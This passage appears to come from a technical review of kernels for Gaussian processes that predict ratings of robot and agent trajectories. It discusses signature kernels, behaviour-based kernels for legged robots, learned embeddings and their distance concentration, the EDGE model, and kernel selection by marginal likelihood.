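The benchmark had 16 time-series datasets, including sign language, handwriting, heartbeats and motion capture. The model predicted the class of each series, and its kernel used levels up to four. Toth and Oberhauser compared it with Gaussian processes on top of LSTM and GRU recurrent neural networks, and with a Gaussian process that compares short windows of the series. They also put a signature kernel on top of the recurrent networks.

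Accuracy is the share of correct classifications. To judge calibration as well, they used the negative log of the probability the model gave to the correct class, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Lower is better. The table shows averages over the 16 datasets.

| Gaussian process | Accuracy | Negative log probability |
|---|---|---|
| Signature kernel | 0.947 | 0.180 |
| Signature kernel on an LSTM | 0.948 | 0.175 |
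| Signature kernel on a GRU | 0.935 | 0.238 |
| Windows | 0.898 | 0.423 |
| LSTM | 0.853 | 0.514 |
| GRU | 0.824 | 0.603 |

The averages differ this much partly because the other models failed badly on a few datasets. On handwritten characters, the LSTM model classified 23 per cent of the series correctly, while the plain signature kernel classified 98 per cent correctly. The signature models did at least moderately well on every dataset, which Toth and Oberhauser attribute to universality. The plain signature model also beat the usual classifier based on dynamic time warping, but the best of the other classifiers without Bayesian uncertainty were slightly more accurate overall.

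The plain signature kernel had the best average rank on the ten datasets with fewer than 300 training series. This is encouraging for a model of ratings, which would have even fewer training series. But only five of the datasets had under 30, and on most of those nearly every model was close to perfect. The exception was a task of telling kicks from punches, with 16 training series and ten test series. The signature kernel got 90 per cent of the test series right, and the models without signatures got 60 to 70 per cent.

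The calibration result covers only class probabilities, so we can't infer from it whether the variance of a predicted numeric rating would be right. A robot that decides when to ask the expert depends on that variance. Toth and Oberhauser also tested a faster version that approximates the kernel with a limited number of features. Even when its predictions were good, its uncertainties could be severely miscalibrated, because a prior built from those features has no variance outside their span. Random-feature approximations for long episodes carry the same risk.

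Much of the paper is about handling large datasets by replacing the training data with a few hundred learned summary points. This is unnecessary with fifty ratings and Gaussian noise.

### The kernel without a last level

The choice of the last level matters more than one might expect. For the loops with unit weights and no clock, the table shows the prediction for the right loop after the left one is rated +1.

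| Levels | k(left, left) | k(left, right) | Similarity | Prediction for right loop (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 3 | −1 | −0.33 | −0.27 (0.91) |
| 0 to 3 | 6 | −4 | −0.67 | −0.53 (0.64) |
| 0 to 4 | 8.7 | −4.7 | −0.54 | −0.43 (0.76) |
| All | 11.1 | −4.8 | −0.43 | −0.35 (0.85) |

The last row includes infinitely many levels. Cass, Piatti and Pei (2025), in *Numerical Schemes for Signature Kernels*, describe how to compute it, using a result that Salvi, Cass and others published in 2021. Let k(s, t) be the kernel between the part of one path up to time s and the part of the other up to time t. Then

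∂²k/∂s∂t = ⟨ẋ(s), ẏ(t)⟩ k, with k = 1 wherever s or t is at its start,

where ẋ and ẏ are the velocities of the two paths. When both paths move on a little, the kernel gains its current value times the inner product of the two small movements. The solution at the end of both paths is the kernel with all its levels.

For paths made of straight pieces, the inner product of the velocities is constant on each cell of a grid that has one row per step of one episode and one column per step of the other. This is the same grid that dynamic time warping fills in. The simplest numerical scheme computes the far corner of a cell from its other three corners. If p is the inner product of the two steps, k₀₀ is the value at the near corner, and k₁₀ and k₀₁ are the values at the two corners between, then

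k₁₁ ≈ k₁₀ + k₀₁ − k₀₀ + ½p(k₁₀ + k₀₁).

This scheme fails on the loops. It gives 2.5 for the left loop with itself and −8 for the left loop with the right one. These values imply a correlation of −3.2, which no valid kernel can produce. Halving every step raises the first value to 8.2, still well short of the true 11.1. A more accurate version, which also uses p², gives 10.5 and −4.3 without halving any steps. The kernel is positive definite in theory, so a negative eigenvalue in a Gram matrix computed this way suggests that the grid is too coarse. Adding noise variance, the usual fix, would hide the problem.

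Halving the steps reduces the error by a factor of about four but quadruples the number of cells. Cass and colleagues note that the scheme becomes inaccurate and unstable for strongly oscillating paths. On each cell, the solution is a power series whose coefficients follow from those on the cell's near edges. The exact values in the table come from solving the equation cell by cell with this series. Cass and colleagues use the series in their first new scheme, which keeps a fixed number N of powers. They prove an error bound with ((N + 1)!)² in its denominator, so the bound falls very quickly as N grows. Their second scheme fits a polynomial through chosen points and converges faster, particularly for oscillating paths. They report an average percentage error several orders of magnitude smaller than the older scheme's, at no greater computational complexity.

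For long episodes the grid is as large as the one for dynamic time warping, but a graphics processor can compute all cells along a diagonal at once, so the time can grow linearly with episode length instead of quadratically. A version with random features also takes time proportional to the length, but it has to truncate the signature at a fixed level.

*SigGPDE* (Lemercier, Salvi and colleagues, 2021) builds a Gaussian process on the untruncated kernel and summarises the data with signature terms. These terms are uncorrelated under the prior, so training doesn't require inverting a matrix. The kernel's derivatives solve a differential equation similar to the kernel's own, so the free parameters can be learned without backpropagating through the solver. The experiments were again on classification, with up to a million time series. SigGPDE was considerably faster than Toth and Oberhauser's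 method and had similar predictive performance.

The free parameters include a scale for each coordinate, and these scales matter more than in most kernels. The inner product at level m grows with the m-th power of both paths' lengths and is divided by (m!)², so longer paths give more weight to higher levels. For two straight walks whose directions differ by 10 degrees, the normalised similarity is 0.99 if each is 1 unit long and 0.22 if each is 100 units long. Recording the same walks in centimetres instead of metres therefore changes how much one episode's rating affects the prediction for another, unless the designer rescales the coordinates or learns their scales.

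### Robot and agent trajectories

None of the studies in this section fits a signature kernel to human ratings of episodes. The Gaussian processes above predict class labels, and the 2026 work on robots uses the kernel as a fixed measure of similarity.

*Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (Sirigiri, de Lara et al., 2026) uses the signature kernel to choose training data for robots that learn by imitating people. The paper turns each demonstration into a path of states, actions and image features. It measures the diversity of n demonstrations by the entropy −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ, where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n and K is the normalised Gram matrix. The exponential of this entropy is roughly the number of distinct demonstrations. At level two, the left and right loops count as 1.9 episodes. Adding the paused loop lowers the count to 1.8, because the collection now contains two copies of one loop.

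The FAKTUAL method picks a subset of demonstrations with high entropy and trains the robot's policy on it. In simulation, policies trained on subsets with higher entropy succeeded more often, with correlations between 0.74 and 1.00. But part of this correlation probably reflects subset size alone, since larger subsets have both more entropy and more training data. Comparing FAKTUAL with random subsets of the same size is a better test. In that comparison, it was clearly better on a simple task of picking up a can. On harder tasks it could do worse than random choice when there were few demonstrations, and it did better only with more. On a real arm, the chosen subset beat the full dataset in three of four tasks.

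Sirigiri and colleagues also tried the global alignment kernel in place of the signature kernel, and it did no better than random selection. This is direct evidence for the signature kernel on robot trajectories, but it comes from one ablation, which measured the success of a trained policy. The best number of levels varied between datasets. In some, success rose with more levels and then fell, which they attribute to noise in the fine detail of the trajectories.

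The experiments also show that the results depend heavily on what goes into the path. The demonstrations of opening a drawer took place under five lighting conditions, but FAKTUAL did not distinguish between the conditions, probably because the image features contained little information about lighting. All the demonstrations were successful, and the method does not measure quality, so an unusual bad trajectory would raise the entropy as much as an unusual good one. An expert's ratings would provide a measure of quality, and the entropy could help choose which episodes to show the expert first, before there are any ratings.

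Haque, Sukkar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robot Skill Learning and Adaptation with Gaussian Processes*, use signature similarity in the reward for a robot arm that learns a skill from one demonstration and adapts it when objects have moved. The reward combines task success, the similarity between the robot's velocities and the demonstrator's, and penalties for ending in the wrong pose or at the wrong time, with hand-tuned weights. The similarity is a normalised signature kernel up to level three, computed separately for linear and angular velocity. Their Gaussian process models the arm's pose as a function of time and doesn't predict rewards.

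The reinforcement learner succeeded in 95 to 100 per cent of 100 simulated runs on each task, and in all ten runs per task on a real arm. Of the versions Haque and colleagues compared, the one without the similarity term matched the demonstrator's velocities least closely. So the term helped preserve the way the demonstrator moved, but the experiment doesn't show whether people would rate the resulting movements more highly.

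A path of velocities contains some information about pace even without a time coordinate, because a faster movement reaches higher velocities. But in a straight reach that starts and ends at rest, the velocity goes out along a line and returns along the same line. The signature cancels this retracing, so it is the same as for an arm that never moved, whatever the direction and speed of the reach. The other terms in the reward have to cover this case. A kernel for ratings would also need time or the positions.

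The working paper *Anticipatory Reinforcement Learning* (Bloch, 2026) uses signatures to represent rewards that depend on a whole path. By universality, which Bloch restates for rewards, a linear function of the signature can approximate any continuous reward on paths to any accuracy. The expected reward is then the same linear function of the expected signature. An agent that can predict the expected signature of its future path can therefore estimate its expected return without simulating many possible futures.

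The posterior mean of a Gaussian process with a signature kernel is also a linear function of the signature, so this approach could work for predicted ratings too. For raters who care about order, it could be the counterpart of planning with step rewards. The approximation theorem gives no estimate of how much data this takes. For a robot arm with seven joints and a clock, levels zero to four contain 4,681 terms. Fifty ratings can't determine 4,681 weights, so the predictions for new episodes depend heavily on the prior, especially the level weights σₘ² and the scale of each coordinate.

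## Similarity from learned summaries of trajectories

A neural network trained on many unrated episodes can compress an episode into far fewer numbers than a signature contains. Between 2017 and 2019, robotics researchers used this idea to tune robot controllers with Bayesian optimisation in ten or twenty trials. Their kernels compared descriptions of what the robot did, but their Gaussian processes predicted a measured cost or score for each controller, not a person's rating.

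### A gait score for a walking robot

ATRIAS is a human-sized robot with two legs and point feet that weighs about 64 kg and walks around a boom. It can't balance on one foot, so a small change to its controller can turn a walk into a fall. Rai, Antonova and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Optimization Using Domain Knowledge on the ATRIAS Biped*, therefore compared controllers by how they walk in a simulator. They computed four numbers for each step, adapted from the measures physiotherapists use to judge human gait:

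- M₁ is 1 if the swinging leg retracts far enough, and 0 otherwise.
- M₂ is 1 if the centre of mass is about as high at the end of the step as at the start.
- M₃ is 1 if the trunk leans about as much at the end as at the start.
- M₄ is the average forward speed.

The gait score of a controller with settings x is

φ(x) = (t_sim/t_max) Σ (M₁ + M₂ + M₃ + M₄),

where the sum runs over the steps, t_sim is the time the simulated robot stayed up and t_max is the time allowed. The kernel is a squared exponential on this single number:

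k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−(φ(x) − φ(x′))²/2ℓ²).

The behaviour-based kernel needs recorded episodes to compare two controllers. Bayesian optimisation compares thousands of untried controllers before each trial, so Rai and colleagues ran the simulations in advance. For their first test on the robot, they simulated 20,000 controllers for 3.5 seconds each and stored the scores in a table. The Gaussian process then predicted a cost measured on the real robot. If the robot fell, the cost was 100 minus the distance it had covered. If it kept walking, the cost was the difference between its speed and the target speed.

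A single number can't describe a walk fully. At 0.5 m/s, a step that passes all three tests adds 3.5 points. A robot that takes 10 such steps and stays up scores 35, and so does one that takes 20 but falls halfway through the allowed time. The kernel treats these two controllers as identical, although their costs on the real robot might differ by almost 100. Rai and colleagues included the factor t_sim/t_max because controllers that step very fast before falling would otherwise get misleadingly high scores, but it only reduces the problem. They suggest giving each of the four measures its own length scale, and leave this to future work.

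Simulated results also don't always carry over to the robot. With a five-setting controller, 276 of 1,000 random choices of settings produced walking in simulation, but only 10 of 100 did on the robot. Rai and colleagues therefore also tried a kernel that accounts for this mismatch. After each trial, they subtract the real run's gait score from the simulated run's. A second Gaussian process predicts this gap, g(x), for untried controllers, and the kernel compares the pairs (φ(x), g(x)). In simulated tests with a 50-setting controller, the extended kernel reached the same cost as the original one in fewer trials.

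A longer article, *Using Simulation to Improve Sample-Efficiency of Bayesian Optimization for Bipedal Robots* (Rai, Antonova and colleagues, 2019), compares this kernel with one on the corrected score φ(x) − g(x). The two kernels can disagree. Suppose controller A scores 35 in simulation and 5 on the robot, while controller B scores 5 in simulation and has no predicted gap. Both corrected scores are 5, so the kernel on corrected scores would count a bad result for A fully against B. The kernel on pairs treats A and B as very different, because their pairs differ by 30 in both entries. It also has the advantage of separate length scales for score and gap, but the article does not compare the two versions in experiments. With either version, every new trial changes g and therefore the kernel. A model of ratings for recorded runs would not need this correction, because the designer could compute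 the gait score from the recording.

### Networks that predict the summary

Designing a gait score requires an understanding of walking. *Deep Kernels for Optimizing Locomotion Controllers* (Antonova, Rai and Atkeson, 2017) replaces the score with neural networks that take the controller's settings as input and are trained on data from short simulations.

The target of the first network is a transformed version of the simulated cost:

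ln(1 + exp(c_walk − cost)),

where c_walk is the average cost of the controllers that walk. If c_walk is 10, a controller with a cost of 5 has the value 5.01, while controllers with costs of 60 and 95 both have values of practically zero. All falls therefore look alike to the kernel, and differences between good walks remain. But this feature depends on the cost, so a new cost function requires a new network.

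The second network predicts eight numbers that summarize the simulated run, including how long the robot walked, how much energy it used, the position and angle of its torso, and where its centre of mass ended up. The kernel is a squared exponential with a separate length scale for each number. The summary doesn't depend on the cost, so it can be reused when the cost changes. Like the other features that record only end states and totals, the summary would probably not distinguish the left loop from the right one.

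Antonova and colleagues tested the summary network in simulation on a controller with 16 settings, where fewer than 2 per cent of random settings made the robot walk. They trained the network on 100,000 controllers simulated on flat ground, then ran the optimisation on rough ground with the masses of the robot's parts changed by up to 15 per cent. With a smooth cost, more than 90 per cent of runs found a walking controller after 25 trials, while a standard kernel on the settings needed more than 90 trials to match this. With a cost that jumps when the robot falls, 70 per cent of runs succeeded after 100 trials, compared with 1 run in 50 for the standard kernel. In the smooth case, the learned summary matched the gait score without hand-designed features for walking.

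In the 2019 article, Rai and colleagues trained the summary network on about half a million simulated controllers and used it to tune nine settings on the physical ATRIAS robot. All five runs with the network found a walking controller within 6 trials, while two of five runs with the standard kernel found one within 10.

### Latent paths

An eight-number summary still requires someone to decide which sensor readings to include. Antonova, Rai and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization in Variational Latent Spaces with Dynamic Compression*, trained a network to compress the whole recorded run instead. Their model is a sequential variational autoencoder, which has three parts:

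- an encoder q(z|τ) that turns a simulated trajectory τ into a short latent path z
- a decoder that reconstructs the trajectory from z
- a network p(z|x) that predicts the latent path from the controller's settings x

Training maximises a lower bound on the probability of the data. The bound increases when the decoder reconstructs the trajectory well and when the latent path agrees with the one predicted from x. Another term in the bound stops the encoder from shrinking its uncertainty about z to nothing. The encoder compressed trajectories of 500 to 1,000 time steps into a latent path of three steps with three numbers each. Recurrent networks learned slowly and often failed at this, so Antonova and colleagues used convolutions over time.

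They first considered applying the behaviour-based kernel to the distributions of latent paths. But variational training tends to underestimate variances, which exaggerates the divergence between two distributions. They therefore compare only the mean paths z̄(x), after scaling each one:

v(x) = (1 − b̄(x)) z̄(x)

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−½ Σᵢ (vᵢ(x) − vᵢ(x′))²/ℓᵢ²).

b̄(x) is the predicted share of time the robot spends in undesirable states, which the designer defines roughly beforehand. For a six-legged robot, these included high joint speeds, a strongly tilted body and elbows hitting the ground. Antonova and colleagues call the scaling "dynamic compression".

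For example, with a latent path of only one number and ℓ = 1, two bad controllers might have z̄ = 3 and z̄ = −3 and both spend 90 per cent of the time in undesirable states (b̄ = 0.9). Without scaling, their similarity is exp(−18), which is almost zero, so the search would have to try both. With scaling, they move to 0.3 and −0.3, and their similarity is 0.84. But a good controller with b̄ = 0 and z̄ = 0.3 then has the same position as the first bad one, because the training doesn't reserve the area around zero for bad controllers. Such collisions are less likely with nine numbers than with one, but they are still possible.

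The hardware tests used Daisy, a robot with six legs and 18 motors. The simulator predicted its walking poorly. For example, one controller that made the robot walk straight in simulation made it turn left on carpet and right on a wooden floor. The score was ten times the distance walked forward minus the number of time steps with excessive joint speed. Antonova and colleagues first tried 60 random controllers, and only 2 made the robot walk more than 1.5 metres in 25 seconds. The table compares all these kernels with the standard squared exponential kernel on the controller's settings.

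| Features in the kernel | Robot and number of settings | Runs that found a walking controller | Same, standard kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gait score | ATRIAS, 5 | 5 of 5 within 3 trials | 3 of 5 within 10 trials |
| Gait score | ATRIAS, 9 | 3 of 3 within 5 trials | 0 of 3 within 10 trials |
| Network trained on the cost | ATRIAS, 5 | 3 of 3 within 2 trials | 3 of 3 within 4 trials |
| Network trained on summaries | ATRIAS, 9 | 5 of 5 within 6 trials | 2 of 5 within 10 trials |
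| Scaled latent paths | Daisy, 11 | 5 of 5 in fewer than 10 trials | 2 of 5 within 10 trials |

No single row is conclusive. If two methods were equally good, a split as uneven as 5 of 5 against 2 of 5 would still occur about one time in six. But all five comparisons favour the kernel that uses simulated behaviour. Antonova and colleagues also found a clear gain on a real robot arm, which had 48 controller settings and had to push two upright objects across a table without tipping them over.

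In simulation, the researchers could test the learned features without the scaling. On the pushing task, the latent paths alone beat the other kernels and matched the scaled version after about 15 trials. On Daisy with 27 settings, they did no better than the standard kernel, so the gain there came from the scaling, and therefore from the designer's list of undesirable states. A network can learn to reconstruct a trajectory from a few numbers without learning which differences matter for the score.

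### Frozen encoders

All these kernels take the controller's settings as input at the time of the search. But the encoder q(z|τ) accepts any trajectory with the same sensors, so a Gaussian process on ratings could use it directly, even for a run that a person steered. The encoder can stay fixed while the ratings come in. It could also be someone else's model, trained on videos, on images with captions, or on the trajectories of other robots. If φ(τ) is the vector it assigns to an episode, the simplest kernel is

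k(τ, τ′) = σ² exp(−‖φ(τ) − φ(τ′)‖²/2ℓ²).

Like the kernel on outcome features, this kernel is valid for any φ. It also takes little compute, because the network processes each episode once and fifty episodes then require only 1,225 distances.

An encoder trained on videos has not learned its features for this particular rater. It may respond to the lighting, the camera angle and the colour of the table, but barely react when a robot's grip slips slightly. The designer can check for this with as few as three episodes, such as two level grasps under different lighting and a tilted grasp under the same lighting as the first. If the features place the first level grasp closer to the tilted grasp than to the other level one, the kernel will wrongly let its rating affect the prediction for the tilted grasp more.

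The choice of encoder also affects whether the kernel is sensitive to the order of frames. Applying an image model to each frame and averaging the vectors gives a mean embedding, which can't distinguish the left loop from the right one unless the agent looks different when it walks the other way. A video model that processes all frames together can represent order. Another option is to keep the sequence of frame vectors and compare sequences with an alignment or signature kernel.

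### When all episodes are equally far apart

Pretrained models often produce vectors with hundreds of entries, and 768 is a common number. Distances between such vectors can be nearly useless. Suppose the vectors of two unrelated episodes are independent, with d independent standard normal entries each. Each entry of their difference has variance 2, so the squared distance is twice a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom:

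mean 2d, standard deviation √(8d), ratio √(2/d).

With d = 768, the mean is 1,536 and the standard deviation is 78, only 5.1 per cent of the mean. The next table gives the kernel value (with σ = 1) for a typical pair and for pairs two standard deviations closer or further apart.

| ℓ | Close pair | Typical pair | Distant pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |
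| 27.7 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

At ℓ = 1, the values are so small that the model returns the prior mean for every new episode. The third row uses ℓ = √768, a natural choice that matches the length scale to the typical distance. With the prior from the earlier examples (mean 5, variance 4, β = 1) and fifty expert-rated episodes averaging 7, the model predicts about 6.9 for every unrated episode, with a variance of about 2.6. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 2, predictions for different episodes typically differ from 6.9 by only about 0.2, so they reflect little more than the average rating.

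A longer length scale doesn't help. As ℓ grows, the kernel approaches a constant plus a multiple of the inner product of the two vectors, so the model becomes a linear regression with 768 features. Even if the rating is a linear function of the embedding, fifty ratings can determine only the part of that function in the span of the fifty rated vectors. For independent features, that part explains on average 50/768 of the variance in ratings, or 6.5 per cent. The problem comes mainly from having too many directions in which two episodes can differ and too few ratings to find out which of them matter, rather than from the exponential formula.

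This calculation is for unrelated episodes. If the vectors of two episodes have a correlation of 0.5 in every entry, their squared distance is typically half as large, and the kernel value at ℓ = √768 is 0.61 instead of 0.37. The kernel can therefore still distinguish episodes that are closely related to a rated one. It can't rank the rest, and when there are few ratings, most new episodes aren't closely related to any rated episode.

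Real embeddings are usually less extreme, because some directions vary much more than others. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction, and the vectors are normally distributed, the ratio of standard deviation to mean becomes √(2/d_eff), with

d_eff = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ².

This effective dimension equals d only when all directions vary equally. If 10 of the 768 directions have variance 10 and the others have variance 0.1, d_eff is about 31 and squared distances vary by 26 per cent. A designer can measure the effective dimension from the distances between unrated episodes. If their squared distances vary by 20 per cent, it is about 2/0.2² = 50.

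#### Remedies

The most common remedy is to keep only the first few principal components of the unrated episodes' vectors. Ten components with equal variance would give a spread of 45 per cent. But these are the directions in which the episodes vary most, and the largest may be the camera angle. Even a summary that captures the trajectories well may not help, as with Daisy, where nine well-chosen numbers were enough to reconstruct the trajectories but didn't improve the search. Fewer numbers do speed up learning if they are the right ones. When Antonova and colleagues enlarged the latent path from 9 to 30 numbers in a simulated pushing task, the unscaled version took longer to overtake the standard kernel.

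Whitening, which rescales every principal direction to the same variance, makes distances concentrate more because it raises the effective dimension to the full 768. Cosine similarity, the usual measure for embeddings, also concentrates. Between independent standard normal vectors in 768 dimensions, it has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036.

Giving each of the 768 entries its own length scale would in principle let the model ignore the irrelevant ones, but fitting that many length scales to fifty ratings risks overfitting, which the next section discusses.

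Another way to get a few meaningful numbers is to use a vision-language model, which maps pictures and sentences to vectors in the same space. The inner product of an episode's vector with the vector for "the box is level" is one feature, and a handful of other sentences can supply more. As with hand-written outcome features, the designer has to guess what the rater cares about, but doesn't need to write code to measure it. The designer can also add a kernel on outcome features to the kernel on the embedding. The sum is a valid kernel, and if the embedding kernel is nearly constant across episodes, the outcome kernel can still distinguish them.

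### Features trained on the reward

The remaining remedy is to train the encoder on the episode reward that the Gaussian process has to predict. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) does this for agents playing games. It aims to explain an agent by finding the steps in an episode that mattered most to the final reward, so it needs a model that both predicts the reward and assigns importance to steps. The rewards came from the games, not from human raters.

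A recurrent network reads the episode one step at a time. At step t, it takes in the state and action and produces a vector h_t that depends on everything up to that point. A small second network turns the last vector into an episode embedding e. The Gaussian process assigns a hidden value F(τ, t) to every step of every episode, with covariance

Cov(F(τ, t), F(τ′, u)) = α_s² k_s(h_t, h′_u) + α_e² k_e(e, e′),

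where k_s and k_e are squared-exponential kernels and α_s and α_e set the weights of the step part and the episode part. The reward of an episode is a weighted sum of its hidden values plus noise:

y = Σₜ wₜ F(τ, t) + ε.

The weights wₜ are the same for all episodes, and Guo and colleagues use them to measure the importance of each time step. Since y is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, this model is also a Gaussian process on whole episodes. Its kernel is

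k(τ, τ′) = α_s² Σₜ Σᵤ wₜ wᵤ k_s(h_t, h′_u) + α_e² (Σₜ wₜ)² k_e(e, e′).

#### What the two parts do

The first term is the double sum of the visitation kernel, with a weight for each time step and recurrent vectors in place of states. The recurrent vectors let the kernel represent order. The left and right loops both reach (1,1) at their third step, but they pass through different corners first, so the network can assign different vectors to the two visits. The second term compares whole episodes, which allows rewards that are not sums of per-step contributions.

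The episode part also keeps the prior variance from becoming too small. Suppose α_s² = α_e² = 2 and every weight is 1/T, so that the model averages over T steps. The first term then has the same weakness as averaged visits, because it gives an episode whose 200 steps are all unlike each other a prior variance of only 2/200 = 0.01. The second term adds 2 whatever the length. But its contribution depends on the sum of the weights, so it disappears if that sum is zero, as when the model learns positive weights for late steps and equally large negative weights for early ones.

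Each weight is tied to a time step, and Guo and colleagues pad all episodes of a game to the same length, 100 or 200 steps. A pause near the start shifts everything after it to different weights. Fixed weights would describe importance badly in a game where the decisive moment can come at any time. Guo and colleagues also tried weights that a small network computes for each episode. In their win-or-lose games, these were slightly less accurate than fixed weights on two of three tasks, which they attribute to overfitting.

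The method penalizes large weights so that fewer steps look important. In the model as written, doubling every wₜ and halving α_s and α_e gives exactly the same kernel. Training could therefore reduce the penalty by shrinking all the weights together and increasing α_s and α_e, without making any step less important. Fixing the total prior variance would prevent this.

#### How the model is fitted

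Guo and colleagues train the whole model jointly, including the recurrent network, the length scales, α_s, α_e, the weights and the noise variance. Maximising the marginal likelihood directly is possible in principle but impractical, because 20,000 episodes of 200 steps give 4 million hidden values, whose covariance matrix would have 16 trillion entries.

They therefore use inducing points, a few hundred artificial inputs Z whose hidden values u summarise the data. The inputs are learned along with everything else. The model approximates the posterior of u by a Gaussian q(u), and the other hidden values follow from u through the usual conditional formulas. Training maximises the evidence lower bound,

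E[log p(y|F)] − KL(q(u)‖p(u)),

which can't exceed the log marginal likelihood. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second penalises moving q(u) far from the prior p(u). If the noise is Gaussian, the first term has an exact formula. For N episodes it is

−(N/2) log(2πσ²) − (1/2σ²) Σᵢ [(yᵢ − μᵢ)² + vᵢ],

where μᵢ and vᵢ are the mean and variance of episode i's weighted sum under q. So an uncertain prediction costs something even if its mean is right. The supplement to *EDGE* prints this formula with the squared errors multiplied by N as well. Taken literally, the best noise variance would then be the total squared error instead of the average, and with 28,000 episodes the model would regard the rewards as almost pure noise. The authors' code may not contain the slip, but anyone who implements the method from the text should correct it.

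With fifty ratings, a designer can again use the exact formulas, which require only a 50 × 50 matrix of episode kernel values. At 200 steps per episode, computing the matrix takes about 50 million evaluations of k_s, which a graphics processor can do quickly. The obstacle is the recurrent network, which has far more parameters than there are ratings.

#### How many rewards it took

Guo and colleagues trained on between 21,500 and 31,900 episodes per game, far more than any person would rate. In three games the model predicted whether the agent would win. In the other two, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum, it predicted the total reward. The total reward in the pole-balancing task is easy to predict with a kernel over the whole run, because the usual reward is one point for each step the pole stays up, so the total equals the length of the episode.

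On the win-or-lose games, the Gaussian process was correct in 99.9, 99.2 and 99.7 per cent of test episodes. A recurrent network with an attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each step, reached 99.9, 99.1 and 98.3 per cent without a Gaussian process. With this many labels, the kernel adds little accuracy. These experiments don't show whether it would help with fewer labels, when the choice of prior matters more.

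The vectors h_t and e have only 4 or 8 entries. Even if all entries varied independently, squared distances between vectors of 8 entries would vary by 50 per cent, so the concentration problem hardly arises.

Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, use the same construction as the first stage of a method for detecting tampered agents. (Junfeng Guo is not the Guo of the earlier paper.) They collect 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps from an agent in a clean environment and fit the additive kernel to the final rewards, with Gaussian noise when the rewards are continuous. Their recurrent networks have 128 or 256 hidden units. The text gives 600 inducing points, but the table of settings for Atari games gives 100. The experiments in the main text measure how well the model's variance reveals tampering, not how accurately the model predicts rewards.

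#### From rewards to ratings

Rating 20,000 episodes by hand is impractical, so a designer might train the encoder to predict measured returns, freeze it, and then fit a Gaussian process to a few dozen ratings. This works only to the extent that the ratings depend on the same features of an episode as the return does, because an encoder trained on returns need not preserve differences that don't affect them.

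Suppose each step in the square-walk example has a reward of −1, so the left and right loops both have a return of −4 and the paused loop has −5. A network trained to predict these returns has to separate the paused loop from the other two but can give the left and right loops the same vector. If it gives them the same vector, the Gaussian process makes the same errors as it did with the final position and the number of steps as features. After observing a 9 for the left loop, it predicts 8.2 for the right loop and less for the paused one.

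Adding a second kernel that isn't learned from the return can fix this. If half of the prior variance comes from the trained kernel and half from the level-two signature kernel, under which the two loops have a similarity of −1/3, the covariance between them falls from 4 to 1.33. The model then predicts 6.1 for the right loop, with a variance of 3.6. The prediction is still too high, but the variance is large enough that a robot that chooses its own questions would ask about that loop.

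## Choosing and checking a kernel when few episodes are rated

The even split between a trained kernel and a signature kernel in the last example was a guess. The ratings contain some information about which kernel to use, but using them for this means the same few dozen numbers have to determine both the kernel and the predictions.

### The marginal likelihood

Let A = K + βI be the covariance of n ratings under a given kernel. The log marginal likelihood is the log of the probability density that the model assigns to those ratings in advance:

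log p(y) = −½ yᵀA⁻¹y − ½ log|A| − (n/2) log 2π.

The first term, the data fit, measures how well the ratings match the covariances that the kernel implies. The second is a complexity penalty that grows with the determinant |A|. This determinant is large when the kernel allows many different sets of ratings, and such a model gives each set a low probability. According to the lecture slides of *Introduction to Machine Learning*, a longer length scale usually worsens the fit and reduces the penalty. The third term depends only on the number of ratings.

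Williams (2006), in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, writes the log marginal likelihood as a sum of log probabilities, one for each rating given the ratings before it. So yᵀA⁻¹y is the sum of the squared prediction errors, each divided by its predicted variance, and |A| is the product of those variances.

Suppose the expert rates the left loop +1 and the right loop −1, with β = 0.25 and normalised kernels. Every kernel predicts 0 for the first rating with a variance of 1.25 (all variances here include noise), so that rating adds 1²/1.25 = 0.8 to the sum. The kernel on corner visits then predicts 0.8 for the right loop, with a variance of 0.45. The actual rating is 1.8 lower, so it adds 1.8²/0.45 = 7.2. The level-two signature kernel predicts −0.27 with a variance of 1.16, so the second rating adds only 0.46.

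| Kernel | Similarity of the loops | Data fit | Complexity | Total, with constant −1.84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner visits | 1 | −4.00 | 0.29 | −5.55 |
| String, pairs of moves | 0.28 | −1.03 | −0.20 | −3.07 |
| Global alignment | 0.06 | −0.84 | −0.22 | −2.90 |
| Corner and next move | 0 | −0.80 | −0.22 | −2.86 |
| Signature, levels 0 to 2 | −0.33 | −0.63 | −0.19 | −2.66 |

The totals for the signature and corner-visit kernels differ by 2.89, so the two ratings are e^2.89, or about 18, times as probable under the signature kernel. This is mostly evidence against counting corners, because the other three kernels also distinguish the loops, and the ratings are at most 1.5 times as probable under the signature kernel as under any of them. Two ratings can't determine how many signature levels to include, since stopping at level three instead of level two changes their probability by a factor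 of only 1.3. If the expert had rated both loops +1, the corner-visit kernel would have been favored 3 to 1.

The result also depends on β. If the designer chooses β by maximum likelihood too, the corner-visit kernel can fit the disagreement as rater inconsistency, with β = 1.41, and its total rises to −3.33. The signature kernel's best total is −2.53, with no noise, and the odds in its favor fall from 18 to about 2. β is therefore worth measuring separately, from repeated ratings.

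### Too many parameters for the ratings

Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, tells students that the marginal likelihood's complexity penalty acts as an automatic Occam's razor and avoids overfitting. That is reasonable for a kernel with two or three free parameters. In one of Williams's examples, the marginal likelihood also worked well with 23 parameters, but that example had 44,484 training points.

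A neural network inside the kernel has thousands of parameters. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober et al., 2021) shows that fitting them by marginal likelihood can overfit worse than ordinary training of the same kind of network. This happens because the marginal likelihood favours correlating all the data points, not only those that belong together (*Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models*, 2024).

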